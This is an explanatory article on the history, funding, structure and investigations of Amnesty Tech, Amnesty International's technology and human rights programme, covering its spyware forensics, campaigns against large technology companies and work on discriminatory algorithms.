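# Amnesty Tech: the history and structure of Amnesty International's technology and human rights programme

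## How did Amnesty come to build a technology programme?

Amnesty Tech is the global technology and human rights programme of Amnesty International, the human rights movement that Peter Benenson founded in 1961. Its staff investigate how governments' and companies' use of technology harms people's rights, and campaign for laws and policies to prevent it. On its page about the programme, Amnesty International says it works on spyware (software that secretly collects information from a person's phone or computer), data collection by companies such as Meta and Google, facial recognition, children's lives online, and the algorithms that governments use to decide who gets housing, healthcare or benefits. Hackers, coders and data scientists work there alongside human rights researchers.

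### The organisation around it

Amnesty International counts more than 10 million people in its movement. Representatives from over 60 countries meet every year in a Global Assembly, which votes on the movement's main decisions and selects its International Board. National organisations, usually called sections, are separate legal entities with their own members. Amnesty International's *2018 Report to Accountable Now* (2020) counted them in 70 countries and territories. Amnesty Tech is part of the International Secretariat, the central body that runs Amnesty's global research and campaigns. The Secretariat has its registered headquarters in London and regional offices in cities such as Dakar, Nairobi, Beirut and Hong Kong.

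Those regional offices were new when the technology work began. The Secretariat had long run its work from London, but under Salil Shetty, then Secretary General, it moved much of that work abroad, finishing in 2017. OpenGlobalRights' *Moving Amnesty closer to the ground is necessary, not simple* sets out Amnesty's case that the move would let staff respond faster and work more closely with local groups. Many staff objected, and a December 2012 commentary in the Taipei Times (2012) described strikes in London and a staff vote of no confidence in management. Amnesty made its first technology appointment also in 2012, so the programme developed while the Secretariat was reorganising.

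Most public information about those early years comes from people who were involved. The fullest account is Sara Baker's *The Journey of Amnesty Tech*, a case study for The Engine Room, an organisation that helps civil society groups use technology. The Engine Room did the research between June and September 2020 with Amnesty's support. Guzman explains in *Weaving tech into human rights work* that it published the study only later. The study draws on programme documents and interviews with eight people. Seven spoke as current or former Amnesty staff, and the eighth, Alix Dunn, had advised the founders informally. Danna Ingleton, then Amnesty Tech's deputy director, was interviewed and also served as the study's project adviser. The Engine Room had also been a partner in Amnesty's first technology project. The study is good evidence of what the founders did and what frustrated them, but much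 weaker evidence of how well the programme worked.

### The Arab Spring and Panic Button

Baker begins with the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread across the Middle East and North Africa from 2011. Social media helped the protests to spread, and people at Amnesty started to discuss what that meant for their own work. The digital communications staff took the first practical step in late 2011 by announcing a technology and human rights pilot, as a colleague recalled in Amnesty International's *Technology, people and solutions* (2012). They proposed an "open innovation challenge", in which Amnesty would pick one human rights problem and invite outside designers and programmers to solve it. The first challenge, on unlawful detention, ran from November 2011 to January 2012 and drew 360 proposals. In 2012 Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as project officer for technology and human rights, the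 first post of its kind there.

One of the proposals became Panic Button, an Android app for human rights defenders such as activists, lawyers and journalists. A user who feared arrest or abduction pressed the phone's power button five times in quick succession. The phone then texted its location to three contacts the user had chosen, and by default it sent a new location every five minutes. The app was disguised as a working calculator so that an attacker who picked up the phone might not notice it.

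Amnesty International's 2015 evaluation *Security is Community* covers a 2014 pilot of an alert app with 120 human rights defenders in Africa, Asia and Latin America. After the public test version came out that June, the app began sending alerts that nobody had triggered, and some contacts believed that something had happened to the user. Only 23 of the 120 participants answered the final survey, but all of them said they would use the app if Amnesty fixed the technical problems. Respondents most valued the planning that went with the app. Each defender had to agree in advance with three contacts on how they would respond to an alert, such as whether to call the police or avoid them.

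Amnesty never found an acceptable fix for the false alarms. O'Carroll, Ingleton and Matsushita later explained that the software was working as programmed. On Android, the app could not directly detect presses of the power button, so it counted each time the screen turned on or off. A burst of text messages could produce the same pattern, and many users received one whenever they bought phone credit. A more complicated trigger would have reduced the false alarms, but activists in Nairobi who tried some alternatives found them too hard to use in an emergency.

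Amnesty retired the app in 2017. In *Panic Button*, which announced the decision, O'Carroll, Ingleton and Matsushita also blamed a lack of money, as the project had won no substantial outside funding since Google awarded it £100,000 in 2013. One of the few funds that supported such tools for years at a time drew on US State Department money, which Amnesty could not accept because of its rule against government funding.

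Panic Button failed as a product, but it was useful inside Amnesty. It gave O'Carroll something concrete to show senior leaders and a reason to talk to them about how technology was changing research and the threats activists faced. Most colleagues at the time still thought of technology as little more than a means of communication.

### From one post to a team

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents that revealed mass surveillance by the United States and other governments. Baker credits the leak with persuading Amnesty's leaders that they needed a dedicated team. In a speech in Mumbai, Secretary General Salil Shetty told students that Amnesty had learned in 2015 that the British government was spying on it, and had gone to court (Shetty, 2016, *Salil Shetty speech to Techfest*). By then he was arguing in public that mass surveillance threatened an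 open society, rather than treating technology only as a medium.

Three people did most of the persuading. Dunn called O'Carroll "the main fire" behind the effort. Sherif Elsayed-Ali had the standing that O'Carroll lacked. RightsCon's speaker biography, *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, lists senior posts at Amnesty including head of refugee and migrants' rights and director of global issues. Elsayed-Ali told Baker that long service had built up "a lot of capital in the organisation", enough to push proposals through. Ingleton came to the subject from the physical protection of defenders, after noticing that they also faced digital threats. Later biographies differ on who founded Amnesty Tech. RightsCon's names Elsayed-Ali as founder, CogX's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali* names him as a co-founder, and Foxglove's *Tanya O'Carroll, Senior Fellow* names O'Carroll as a co-founder. Baker's account is more consistent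 with shared credit.

Even with that support, the team grew slowly. Amnesty took about a year and a half to commit one and a half posts, made up of O'Carroll's full-time job and half of Elsayed-Ali's time as manager. It took another year to add a full-time manager and a researcher, which brought the team to three.

In 2015 the team gained its first technologist through a fellowship run by the Ford Foundation and the software organisation Mozilla, which placed technical experts in advocacy groups for ten months. In *Spotlight on Amnesty International*, O'Carroll had advertised for someone who could help staff understand the mechanics of the internet well enough to challenge laws on censorship and surveillance. Mozilla named Tim Sammut as the fellow. O'Carroll told Baker that the placement was "a real gamechanger", because a technologist gave researchers a new language and the team credibility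 with management. O'Carroll also began to wonder what would happen if every regional office had a technologist.

### Who paid

The founders promised that the programme would be "budget neutral", meaning it would use Amnesty's existing resources until outside money arrived. This made it easier for leaders to agree, and the founders then had to raise the money. Amnesty Germany, led by Secretary General Markus N. Beeko, paid for three positions, including a hacker in Berlin. Baker describes both this hacker and the 2015 fellow as the first technologist. The fellow was probably the first to work at Amnesty, and the hacker the first that Amnesty employed itself.

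The Ford Foundation was the other early backer, though accounts of its first grant differ slightly. O'Carroll, Ingleton and Matsushita wrote that $125,000 from Ford in 2012 paid for a part-time technology post, the innovation challenge and the first version of Panic Button. Ford's grant database lists $125,000 approved in December 2012 to finish and test the app. That money can hardly have paid for a challenge that had closed in January. Either Ford had given money earlier or the three writers merged two stages of the story.

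The Ford Foundation's later grants widened in purpose from one app to an entire programme. In June 2017 the foundation approved $200,000 to place technologists in Amnesty's regional offices. In July 2020 it approved $400,000 in core support for Amnesty Tech, and in 2024 it approved a further grant of $650,000, which ran until May 2026.

### When Amnesty Tech began

Sources give three dates for the programme's beginnings. Baker traces the work to 2012, when O'Carroll was appointed, and dates the launch of a larger research programme to 2018, after the team had grown and could attract outside funding. Digital Rights Community's *Amnesty International's Security Lab*, a profile based on an interview with staff member Molly Rose Freeman Cyr, dates Amnesty Tech "as an independent program" to 2019.

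The two accounts are compatible, since a team can expand one year and become independent the next. It is unclear from either account whether independence meant a separate budget, a place on the organisation chart or just a name. Amnesty also launched the Security Lab, the programme's digital forensics unit, in 2019, which may have affected how its staff remember the date. So the work began in 2012, a small team was in place by about 2015, and the programme in its present form dates from 2018 or 2019.

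### Trouble inside Amnesty

Many Amnesty researchers regarded surveillance as a hazard of human rights work that careful activists had to put up with. The technology team wanted them to treat it as a violation in itself, and to document and oppose it as they would unlawful detention. Ingleton recalled that the first investigators had to invent a method, defend it, and persuade colleagues that the subject belonged in an Amnesty report. According to O'Carroll, their reports slowly began to change attitudes.

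Managing technologists was harder than expected. The best evidence comes from Tech Empowerment, the project funded by Ford's 2017 grant, which *Amnesty Tech Empowerment* (Baker, 2022) describes in detail. Amnesty had been giving human rights defenders one-off security training and had seen little lasting change in their behaviour. From 2018 it tried longer-term support instead, with one technologist in West Africa and one in East Africa, each meant to support a few local organisations for two years.

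Both technologists worked among colleagues who knew little about technology and were unsure what the technologists' role was. Mark Kiggundu, in East Africa, said that most people took him for "the IT guy". Amnesty Tech and the regional offices managed the two men jointly, and country teams also had a say, so a request could need several layers of approval even during a digital attack. The technologists had never dealt with grant rules, and a colleague remarked that people who could take malware apart struggled to fill in a spreadsheet about their activities.

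In East Africa the project supported four organisations. At those Baker interviewed, staff had learned to recognise sensitive data and use secure email, and one partner kept its documents safe while South Sudan's security service was pursuing it. But trained people left when their contracts ended, and partners found that a technologist in a regional office was too far away to help in an emergency. In West Africa few organisations met Amnesty's criteria, so the technologist there built a network of individual volunteers across eight countries. Ingleton admitted that the team still had "a lot of questions" about whether the model was right.

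Amnesty decided not to continue the support because it took too many resources. The team had also noticed that when technologists cleaned a human rights defender's device, they destroyed the evidence of who had attacked it. The team built a tool to record the data before cleaning a device, and the programme turned towards researching digital threats, offering security training only as part of research projects.

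To address some of the staffing problems, Ingleton gave the first regional technologists extra support for six months, and the programme began recruiting people who already understood human rights and could tolerate bureaucracy. For every technologist it hired, it also looked for someone with a traditional human rights background, such as a lawyer or researcher, who could explain the work to everyone else. Slow approvals were harder to fix. In 2020 Claudio Guarnieri, then head of the Security Lab, still described the effort as carving out space in a "massive organisation".

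The team's location was also a concern. By 2020 most of the team worked in Berlin, with others in places such as London and Toronto, while many of the people it wanted to help lived in the Global South. O'Carroll said Amnesty did not want a centre of expertise in the Global North with a partial view of the world, but conceded that this had been its history. The programme responded with a Ford-funded fellowship to train people from the Global South to examine devices for malware, though this does not change who leads the programme.

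Some interviewees also feared that Amnesty's size and connections would push smaller organisations out of the field. Baker reports no specific measure to prevent this, and notes that the same power made the work possible. Local groups had voiced a similar worry when Amnesty opened its regional offices. According to the piece in OpenGlobalRights, experience had reassured them, though this is Amnesty's own account.

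### Fifteen staff and a place in the strategy

When Baker wrote in 2020, Amnesty Tech had 15 people in seven countries working on surveillance, digital attacks, and AI and big data. It was one of two flagship research programmes at the International Secretariat. The team had spent years pitching its relevance to Amnesty's sections, but the Covid-19 pandemic led sections to seek its advice on the contact-tracing apps their governments were introducing. The programme later grew to 30 people, according to *News & Commentary written by Damini Satija*, the ACLU's author page for one of its subsequent directors.

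Baker adds that Amnesty, in a strategy for 2021 to 2028, had made the team's plans to challenge large technology companies one of its global priorities. Those dates come from a draft, which Amnesty International (2020) summarised that February. The final framework, from Amnesty International (2021), runs from 2022 to 2030 and has two global priorities: freedom of expression and civic space, and equality and non-discrimination. Technology comes under the first rather than being a separate priority, and one intended outcome is that rules on spyware, AI, data protection and surveillance meet human rights standards.

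The difference affects funding, because every Amnesty body must devote 80% of its human rights resources to the two priorities or explain why it has not. Work on spyware or surveillance counts towards the 80%, but it competes for resources with everything else under the same heading. The framework also makes corporate accountability, "including for the technology sectors", one of three "common lenses" that staff must apply to all their work. A researcher studying refugees or prisons is therefore supposed to consider what part companies play, including technology companies.

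## What are the programme's units, who runs them and what do they do?

In mid-2020 Amnesty Tech had 15 staff in three teams, which Baker lists as Disrupting Surveillance, the Security Lab, and AI and Big Data. By early 2025 the programme had four units, according to Digital Rights Community: the Security Lab, Big Tech Accountability, Children and Youth Digital Rights, and the Algorithmic Accountability Lab.

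The AI and Big Data team covered two subjects that later got a unit each. *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, the Forum on the Arms Trade's biography of the team's head, mentions opposition to the "surveillance-based business model" of large technology companies, Amnesty's term for earning money by collecting data about people and using it to target advertising and content. The team also worked on accountability for the design and use of new technologies. Big Tech Accountability now deals with the companies, and the Algorithmic Accountability Lab investigates governments' use of algorithms. Disrupting Surveillance has no obvious successor, but its work seems to have moved to the Security Lab, which now employs campaigners as well as technologists and argues for tighter rules on spyware.

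The programme doubled to 30 people as it reorganised. *Damini Satija*, Amnesty International USA's undated biography of one of the programme's later directors, lists seven people in the Algorithmic Accountability Lab.

### Directors and unit heads

O'Carroll was director in 2020 and Ingleton was deputy director. Rasha Abdul-Rahim, who had worked on arms control and policing at Amnesty, also became a deputy director and ran the AI and Big Data team. Neither the Forum on the Arms Trade's biography nor GISWatch's *Rasha Abdul-Rahim* gives dates or lists her as director, so it is uncertain whether she ran the programme after O'Carroll. Satija, who had advised a British government body on data ethics, joined Amnesty to set up the Algorithmic Accountability Lab. She became interim director of the programme and later director, and Likhita Banerji took over the lab.

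Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian security researcher who had spent a decade investigating surveillance companies, headed the Security Lab in 2020. He still headed it in 2022, when he spoke at the Berlin conference re:publica. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who is from Ireland, was leading the lab by January 2026, according to DLD's *Donncha Ó Cearbhaill*, and still led it that September. A speaker biography from May 2025, *Pat de Brún*, lists de Brún, a human rights lawyer, as head of Big Tech Accountability and deputy director of Amnesty Tech.

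All of them worked for the central programme, but some of Amnesty's national sections have their own technology staff. The best known are at Amnesty USA, which ran a Silicon Valley Initiative under Michael Kleinman. Amnesty International USA's *Michael Kleinman* gives his later title as senior director of technology and human rights, with a brief that included online harassment, generative AI and technology's effect on reproductive rights. The sections' work overlaps with the central programme's. Amnesty Germany, for example, raises money for the Security Lab, and Amnesty USA publishes the central programme's findings on its own website.

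### How the Security Lab examines a phone

An investigation usually starts when someone suspects that their phone or account is under attack. Journalists, activists and civil society groups can ask for help through a form on the lab's website, and the lab examines their devices free of charge. Some have already received a warning from Apple, which alerts customers when it believes that spyware operators have targeted them.

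The lab then copies data from the device. On an iPhone this is often a backup, which contains messages, browsing history and records of which programs have used the network. The lab searches this material with its Mobile Verification Toolkit, which it released in 2021 as open-source software so that anyone can run it or inspect the code. The toolkit compares the data with a list of known traces of spyware. A trace might be a web address that attackers have used to deliver the spyware, or the name of a program that has no legitimate reason to be on the phone.

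A match can be strong evidence, especially when several traces appear in the right order, such as a visit to a malicious address followed seconds later by an unknown program starting. The absence of a match proves much less, because spyware can delete its own traces, the toolkit finds only what researchers have already catalogued, and Android phones keep fewer useful records than iPhones.

For important cases, the lab asks outsiders, most often the Citizen Lab, to check its work. The Citizen Lab is a research group at the University of Toronto that does similar forensics. Amnesty Germany's fundraising prospectus, *Projektskizze zum Security Lab / Amnesty Tech*, lists the lab's three tasks as helping individuals, exposing abuses and preparing evidence for lawsuits. The lab also reports software flaws to companies such as Google so that they can fix them.

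Lawsuits have been difficult. In 2018 an Amnesty staff member received a WhatsApp message with a link that Amnesty traced to Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Amnesty then supported a case asking an Israeli court to order the defence ministry to revoke NSO's export licence. The court decided in January 2020 to hear the case behind closed doors, and rejected it that July for lack of evidence, leaving the licence in place. Baker still counts the case as progress because it made NSO better known and showed that campaigners could use existing courts.

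In 2020, Amnesty's technologists analysed the Qatari government's Covid-19 contact-tracing app and found a flaw that, by Baker's account, exposed the personal data of millions of people. They alerted the authorities the night before the app became compulsory, and the authorities fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

### The Pegasus Project

The lab became widely known through an investigation published in July 2021. Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, a non-profit that continues the work of threatened journalists, had obtained a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. They believed NSO's government customers had selected these numbers as possible targets. More than 80 journalists from 17 news organisations worked to identify the owners, with the Security Lab as technical partner. Guarnieri led the technical investigation, according to re:publica's *Claudio "Nex" Guarnieri*.

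The lab had to examine the phones because a phone number's presence on the list did not show that anyone had attacked the device. It tested 67 phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37, of which 23 showed a successful infection and 14 an attempted one. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had since replaced the phone. The Citizen Lab reviewed the method and checked a sample of the results.

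These figures cannot be scaled up to the whole list, because the 67 phones were far from a random sample. They belonged to people whom the journalists could identify and who agreed to a test. But finding traces on more than half of them would be a remarkable coincidence if the list had nothing to do with Pegasus, as NSO maintained. The company still insists that its spyware is for fighting terrorism and crime, and that it stops any abuse it discovers.

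Investigators found Pegasus on the phone of Khadija Ismayilova, an investigative journalist in Azerbaijan. According to Amnesty's prospectus, she lay awake trying to remember which messages she had sent and to whom, afraid that she had put others in danger. In Thailand, attackers infected the iPhone of the student activist Niraphorn Onnkhaow 14 times.

### Unlocked phones in Serbia

Police who have physical access to a phone may not need expensive spyware like Pegasus. In December 2024 Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities were unlocking the phones of journalists and activists with equipment from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells tools for extracting data from phones. The authorities then installed NoviSpy, a previously unknown Android spyware program, on some of the phones.

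The journalist Slaviša Milanov, for instance, had to leave his phone at a police station's reception during a traffic stop in February 2024. When he got it back, he noticed odd changes to its settings and asked the Security Lab to look at it. The lab found evidence that someone had unlocked the phone with Cellebrite's product and installed NoviSpy, which could take screenshots and switch on the microphone. The Serbian police called the report incorrect, and the intelligence agency said it acted within the law.

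The investigation also helped Android users outside Serbia. Amnesty passed its evidence to Google's security researchers, who identified a flaw in Qualcomm chips used in many Android phones, and Qualcomm issued a fix in October 2024. In February 2025 the lab described a second case, in which police had taken a student protester's phone on 25 December 2024. Records on the device showed that Cellebrite's equipment had bypassed the lock screen by exploiting flaws in how Android handles USB devices. Google had begun to fix these flaws earlier that month, after Amnesty warned it about them based on a case in another country. Cellebrite said it had stopped the relevant customers in Serbia from using its products.

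This is an unusually concrete result for human rights work, because software updates protect everyone who installs them, whatever the Serbian government does. That protection doesn't last forever, since companies like Cellebrite keep looking for new flaws.

### Who was behind the attack?

Finding spyware on a phone usually identifies the product but not the customer who used it, though this varied across the Security Lab's findings in 2026.

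In February the lab reported on Teixeira Cândido, a journalist in Angola. Between April and June 2024 someone posing as a group of students sent Cândido friendly WhatsApp messages, followed by malicious links. When he clicked one on 4 May, it infected his iPhone with Predator, spyware sold by Intellexa, according to Security Affairs' *Intellexa’s Predator spyware infected Angolan journalist’s device, Amnesty reports*. The lab examined the links and their domain names and tied them to Predator "with high confidence", but it could not tell which customer had sent them. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) adds that Intellexa did not answer a letter about the findings. The lab had already verified and analysed Intellexa's leaked internal records for several media partners in December 2025.

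In Serbia, circumstantial evidence pointed to the state. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, announced in September that it had identified 14 targets, including a member of parliament, in the months before and around local elections. Amnesty confirmed a new version of NoviSpy on two devices, and the Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus on a student activist's phone. One of the NoviSpy infections came after the authorities took a student's phone during questioning. Ó Cearbhaill told CyberScoop that the evidence suggested Serbian authorities were infecting phones while their owners were in detention (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). The investigators could not name the operator who used Pegasus to infect the student activist's phone remotely.

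Amnesty first published forensic evidence of Pegasus on Moroccan activists' phones in 2019. The Moroccan government has repeatedly denied using spyware against its citizens. After Amnesty published another report in 2020, Morocco World News reported that an unnamed security source had told the newspaper Le360 that the Moroccan services had no relationship with NSO and that Amnesty's findings were baseless. Forensic evidence alone could not settle the dispute, because traces on a phone do not identify who bought the spyware.

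On 1 October 2026 Amnesty named the Direction générale de la surveillance du territoire, a domestic intelligence agency, as the operator of Pegasus in Morocco. Its new evidence included testimony from a former security agent, leaked surveillance data, government records of spyware targets and archives from surveillance companies. In its press release, which allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026) reproduces, Amnesty also accuses the intelligence services of working with phone shops to sell targets phones with spyware already installed. Forbidden Stories' *How did Morocco become addicted to tracking down its opponents with spyware* calls the agent "Safir" and reports that other security sources and internal documents confirmed the account. The claim about the agency is therefore much stronger than in 2020, though it depends partly on people whom outsiders cannot question.

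### Training and money

The lab cannot examine every suspicious phone, so it trains others. Its Digital Forensics Fellowship began in 2022. The 2025 round offered five to seven places to human rights defenders, journalists or technologists, who would receive £500 a month while training from April to July. Molly Rose Freeman Cyr, who leads the lab's training, told Digital Rights Community that private companies had also started to offer activists forensic help, often without being open about their motives or what they did with the data. Amnesty does work with companies on training, and in 2026 it announced a partnership with Surfshark, which sells privacy software, to train digital human rights defenders.

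Amnesty Germany's prospectus put the Security Lab's costs for 2022 at €318,055. This is a small budget for a team facing companies that charge governments millions. Staff accounted for about 94% of the total, travel for €9,500, rent for €4,700 and hardware for €4,000.

### The case against Google and Facebook

In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would comply with state censorship. In an early campaign against a technology company, Amnesty called on Google to drop the project and, as Baker recounts, coordinated closely with Google employees who opposed it. Reports in December 2018 suggested that Google had halted the work, and a Google executive told the US Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended it. Google faced pressure from several sources, and the employees' protests may well have mattered more than Amnesty's campaign.

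*Surveillance Giants*, published in November 2019, was more ambitious because it objected to how Google and Facebook made their money. Amnesty argued that people now need services like search and social media to take part in ordinary life, and that the two companies dominated these services. The companies made access depend on collecting data about users, including data from other websites and apps. Because people needed the services, their consent was not really free. Amnesty also argued that the harm went beyond privacy, because detailed profiles let companies and advertisers influence people's opinions and treat groups differently, and systems built to hold attention tend to spread inflammatory content.

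Amnesty therefore argued that better privacy settings would not be enough. It wanted governments to ban companies from requiring people to accept tracking for advertising in order to use a service. Facebook rejected the description of its business as surveillance, saying that people chose to sign up and that advertising kept the service free. Google said it had given users more control over their data. The disagreement is largely about whether people can realistically leave these services. The claim that they can't is easier to dispute for a social network with several rivals than for a search engine that most of the world uses.

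Amnesty International's *Breaking up with Big Tech* (August 2025) treats the market power of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple as a human rights problem in itself.

### Meta in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Hungary

Amnesty's investigations of Meta, Facebook's parent company, apply the argument about inflammatory content to particular countries. De Brún led the first, on Myanmar, where a military campaign in 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Amnesty argued in September 2022 that Meta's algorithms had promoted anti-Rohingya posts because they attracted reactions, and that the company had ignored years of warnings from local activists. It said Meta owed the Rohingya compensation. Meta had described a less active role, portraying itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused and that had moderated content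 too weakly, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022).

Meta answered that it supported efforts to hold Myanmar's military accountable and had given data to United Nations investigators. It has refused to fund a $1 million education project that Rohingya refugees requested, saying it does not directly engage in philanthropy.

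In October 2023 Amnesty made a similar argument about Ethiopia's civil war of 2020 to 2022. It focused on Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in November 2021 after Facebook posts named and accused him. His son Abrham had reported the posts to Facebook. Abrham and an Amnesty staff member are suing Meta in Kenya, seeking a victims' fund and changes to its algorithms. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. Meta has responded that its rules forbid incitement and that it invests heavily in enforcing them.

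The strongest evidence, from internal documents and the testimony of people who had warned Meta, shows that the company understood the danger. It is harder to establish how much violence the algorithms caused, because nobody can observe the same conflict without them. Amnesty claims that Meta contributed to the violence, which requires less proof than claiming that the killings would not otherwise have happened.

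In September 2026 Amnesty said that Meta had not adequately acted on foreseeable and well-documented risks to LGBTI people in Hungary. El Mostrador's *Amnistía Internacional critica la inacción de Meta ante los mensajes anti-LGTBIQ+* (2026) reports that some posts promoting violence were still online in March 2026 although people had reported them. Siguenza (2026), under the same title, presented the accusation as a complete failure to act. The summary in Amnesty International USA's *Hungary* (2026) is narrower, because it allows that Meta may have taken some action but not enough.

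The month before, Amnesty had also tested whether Facebook would catch advertisements containing disinformation about Brazil's October presidential election. Amnesty International USA's *Brazil* (2026) refers to Meta's "failure" in its headline, but in its summary concludes only that Meta "may be failing" to deal with the problem.

### Children and young people

The children's unit studies how platforms affect young users and campaigns with young people for safer designs. Its main target has been TikTok. For a 2023 investigation, Amnesty and two partner organisations set up accounts for fictional 13-year-olds interested in mental health. After five or six hours, nearly half the videos TikTok showed these accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, some romanticising suicide. TikTok told Amnesty that it was developing a company-wide process for assessing its effects on human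 rights. By November 2025, more than 170,000 people had backed a petition asking TikTok to change its "toxic and addictive design", according to Amnesty International Ireland. In February 2026, Amnesty called on the European Commission to use its existing powers against the company.

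## How did AI become central to its work?

Amnesty first took up AI because of weapons. In 2013 it joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Abdul-Rahim, who later ran the AI and Big Data team, was working on arms control at the time. She told the Future of Life Institute that this was when she began to look more closely at AI and its effects on human rights.

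Amnesty put its case against these weapons to a human rights commission of the US Congress in *May 22 Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It argued that a machine cannot judge a person's intentions or decide whether an attack is proportionate, as the laws of war require. It also argued that police officers need to empathise and negotiate to keep force to a minimum, which a machine cannot do. A court could not punish a machine, and its commanders might be unable to foresee what it would do.

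### The 2017 initiative

Amnesty widened its work on AI beyond weapons in June 2017, when Shetty announced an AI and Human Rights Initiative at the AI for Good Global Summit, a United Nations event in Geneva. His speech, *Artificial Intelligence for good* (2017), described two possible versions of 2037. In one, automation had destroyed hundreds of millions of jobs, and AI systems decided who could get healthcare, work or a mortgage. In the other, AI corrected bias and took over dangerous jobs, and the law made clear who was responsible for it. Shetty urged the audience to judge their choices by the effect on the worst-off person. He gave the example of a Roma girl he had met at a Czech school that many non-Roma children had left when Roma children arrived.

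The initiative's main task was to develop human rights principles for AI. Amnesty also promised to research AI systems already in use, starting with policing, and said it would explore how AI could help human rights work.

Bacciarelli, the technology team's engagement lead, set out the position more fully in an article after the summit. She thought AI could do good if its developers took human rights seriously from the start. She worried mainly about bias and opacity. Software that learns from biased records can repeat the bias, and even the developers of deep learning systems could not explain how their systems reached a decision. One of her examples came from Idaho, where software using flawed data had cut, without explanation, the Medicaid support of 4,000 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities.

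Autonomous weapons were the only technology Bacciarelli wanted to ban outright. She considered facial recognition fairly harmless for tagging friends on Facebook, but sinister when police used it on protesters. She wrote that human-level AI "remains in the realm of science fiction". Amnesty was concerned with software that already influenced decisions about people, and its later research kept that focus.

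The promised research on policing came out in May 2018 and examined the "Gangs Matrix", a database in which London's Metropolitan Police gave automated risk scores to suspected gang members. Amnesty found that 78% of the people on it were black, a much higher share than in the city's population or among those responsible for serious youth violence. Besides the scoring software, the problems included unclear police rules about whom to add and how to share the data.

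Amnesty was still fairly optimistic. In its statement to Congress that month, it said AI could widen access to medical diagnosis and urged the US government to invest in AI for the public interest.

Amnesty was also using AI. For a study published in December 2018, more than 6,500 volunteers labelled tweets that mentioned any of 778 women politicians and journalists in Britain and the United States. Element AI, a Canadian company, used the labels to estimate that these women had received 1.1 million abusive or problematic tweets in 2017, and trained a model to recognise such tweets. Volunteers could not have read every tweet, so the project showed colleagues a practical use for the technology that Amnesty was criticising elsewhere.

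### The Toronto Declaration

Amnesty and the digital rights organisation Access Now launched the first set of principles, the Toronto Declaration, on 16 May 2018. It covers discrimination by machine learning systems, meaning software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

According to the Toronto Declaration's *Authors* page, the five lead drafters were Bacciarelli and Joe Westby from Amnesty, and Fanny Hidvegi, Estelle Massé and Drew Mitnick from Access Now. A steering committee of academics and campaigners, including Elsayed-Ali, helped shape the text. The day before the launch, about 30 people edited it together at Element AI's offices in Toronto, among them staff from Facebook, Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office.

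Elsayed-Ali summarised the demands in openDemocracy's *Human rights and artificial intelligence*. States should disclose where they use machine learning in public services, identify the risks and set up independent oversight. They should be especially cautious in the justice system, and make clear who is legally responsible for each decision. Companies should look for discriminatory effects in their systems and act to prevent them. If a system carries a significant risk of abuse, they should have it independently audited. They should also publish technical specifications, the sources of their training data and samples of it. People whose rights a system has violated should be able to get a remedy.

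Many companies and governments were writing ethical principles for AI at the time. Elsayed-Ali noticed that these rarely gave human rights more than a passing mention. Some people also argued that AI ethics should depend on culture, which he feared would leave people in some countries with weaker protection. The Toronto Declaration's *Human rights and AI* also objects that ethical principles are not "universal, measurable or enforceable". Human rights law already existed and included ways of holding abusers to account. The drafters concentrated on equality partly because there was already evidence of discrimination, and partly because so many contributors needed a narrow subject.

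The Declaration has no legal force of its own, although Access Now (2018) presented it as a "legally binding" framework. Only the treaties behind it are binding, and only on the states that have joined them. The Declaration's demands on companies draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding. A company could therefore refuse to publish samples of its training data without breaking international law. Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed the Declaration at its launch, and more than ten rights organisations had done so within a week. The drafters hoped that states and companies would follow. Elsayed-Ali acknowledged that engineers would need practical guidelines before they could apply it.

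### From principles to investigations

Over the next few years Amnesty looked more closely at particular government systems. It researched facial recognition in the Occupied Palestinian Territories and in New York City, where the authorities had used the technology to watch Black Lives Matter protests in 2020.

Welfare became another major subject. In 2021 Amnesty reported that a Dutch algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had given higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government later withdrew the system and compensated people.

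Satija set up the Algorithmic Accountability Lab to study AI in welfare and social security, according to the ACLU. The lab most likely started in 2022, because it led an investigation in Denmark that began in May of that year.

In 2023, Amnesty investigated Serbia's Social Card registry, a government database used in deciding who receives social assistance, after a local group called the A11 Initiative asked for help. After the registry was introduced, many people, particularly Roma and people with disabilities, lost their support and struggled to buy food or pay bills. By the following year Amnesty had taken a firmer line than in 2017, arguing in *Governments' adoption of unchecked technologies in social protection systems undermines rights* (2024) that governments must never deploy a system if they cannot effectively prevent the harm it might do to human rights.

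### Inside Denmark's welfare algorithms

The lab's Danish investigation shows how the lab works when an agency gives it only part of the evidence. Udbetaling Danmark, a public authority, took over paying many benefits from local councils after 2012. ATP, a pension company, administers the benefits on its behalf. About half of Danish adults receive some form of state support.

The law lets Udbetaling Danmark combine government records on people's homes, families, citizenship, income and tax without their consent. The authority's algorithms search the data for current recipients who may be claiming benefits wrongly, and produce a "wonderlist" of cases for human investigators. Tip-offs from other officials or neighbours can also lead to an investigation. In 2019 the authority was reportedly using about 60 algorithms.

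Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) draws on research conducted between May 2022 and April 2024. The lab and Amnesty Denmark interviewed officials, academics, journalists and benefit recipients, and held focus groups with 12 people with disabilities. They also surveyed caseworkers in 25 women's shelters. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that had already investigated the authority, shared documents with them. Freedom of information requests then produced redacted papers on four algorithms.

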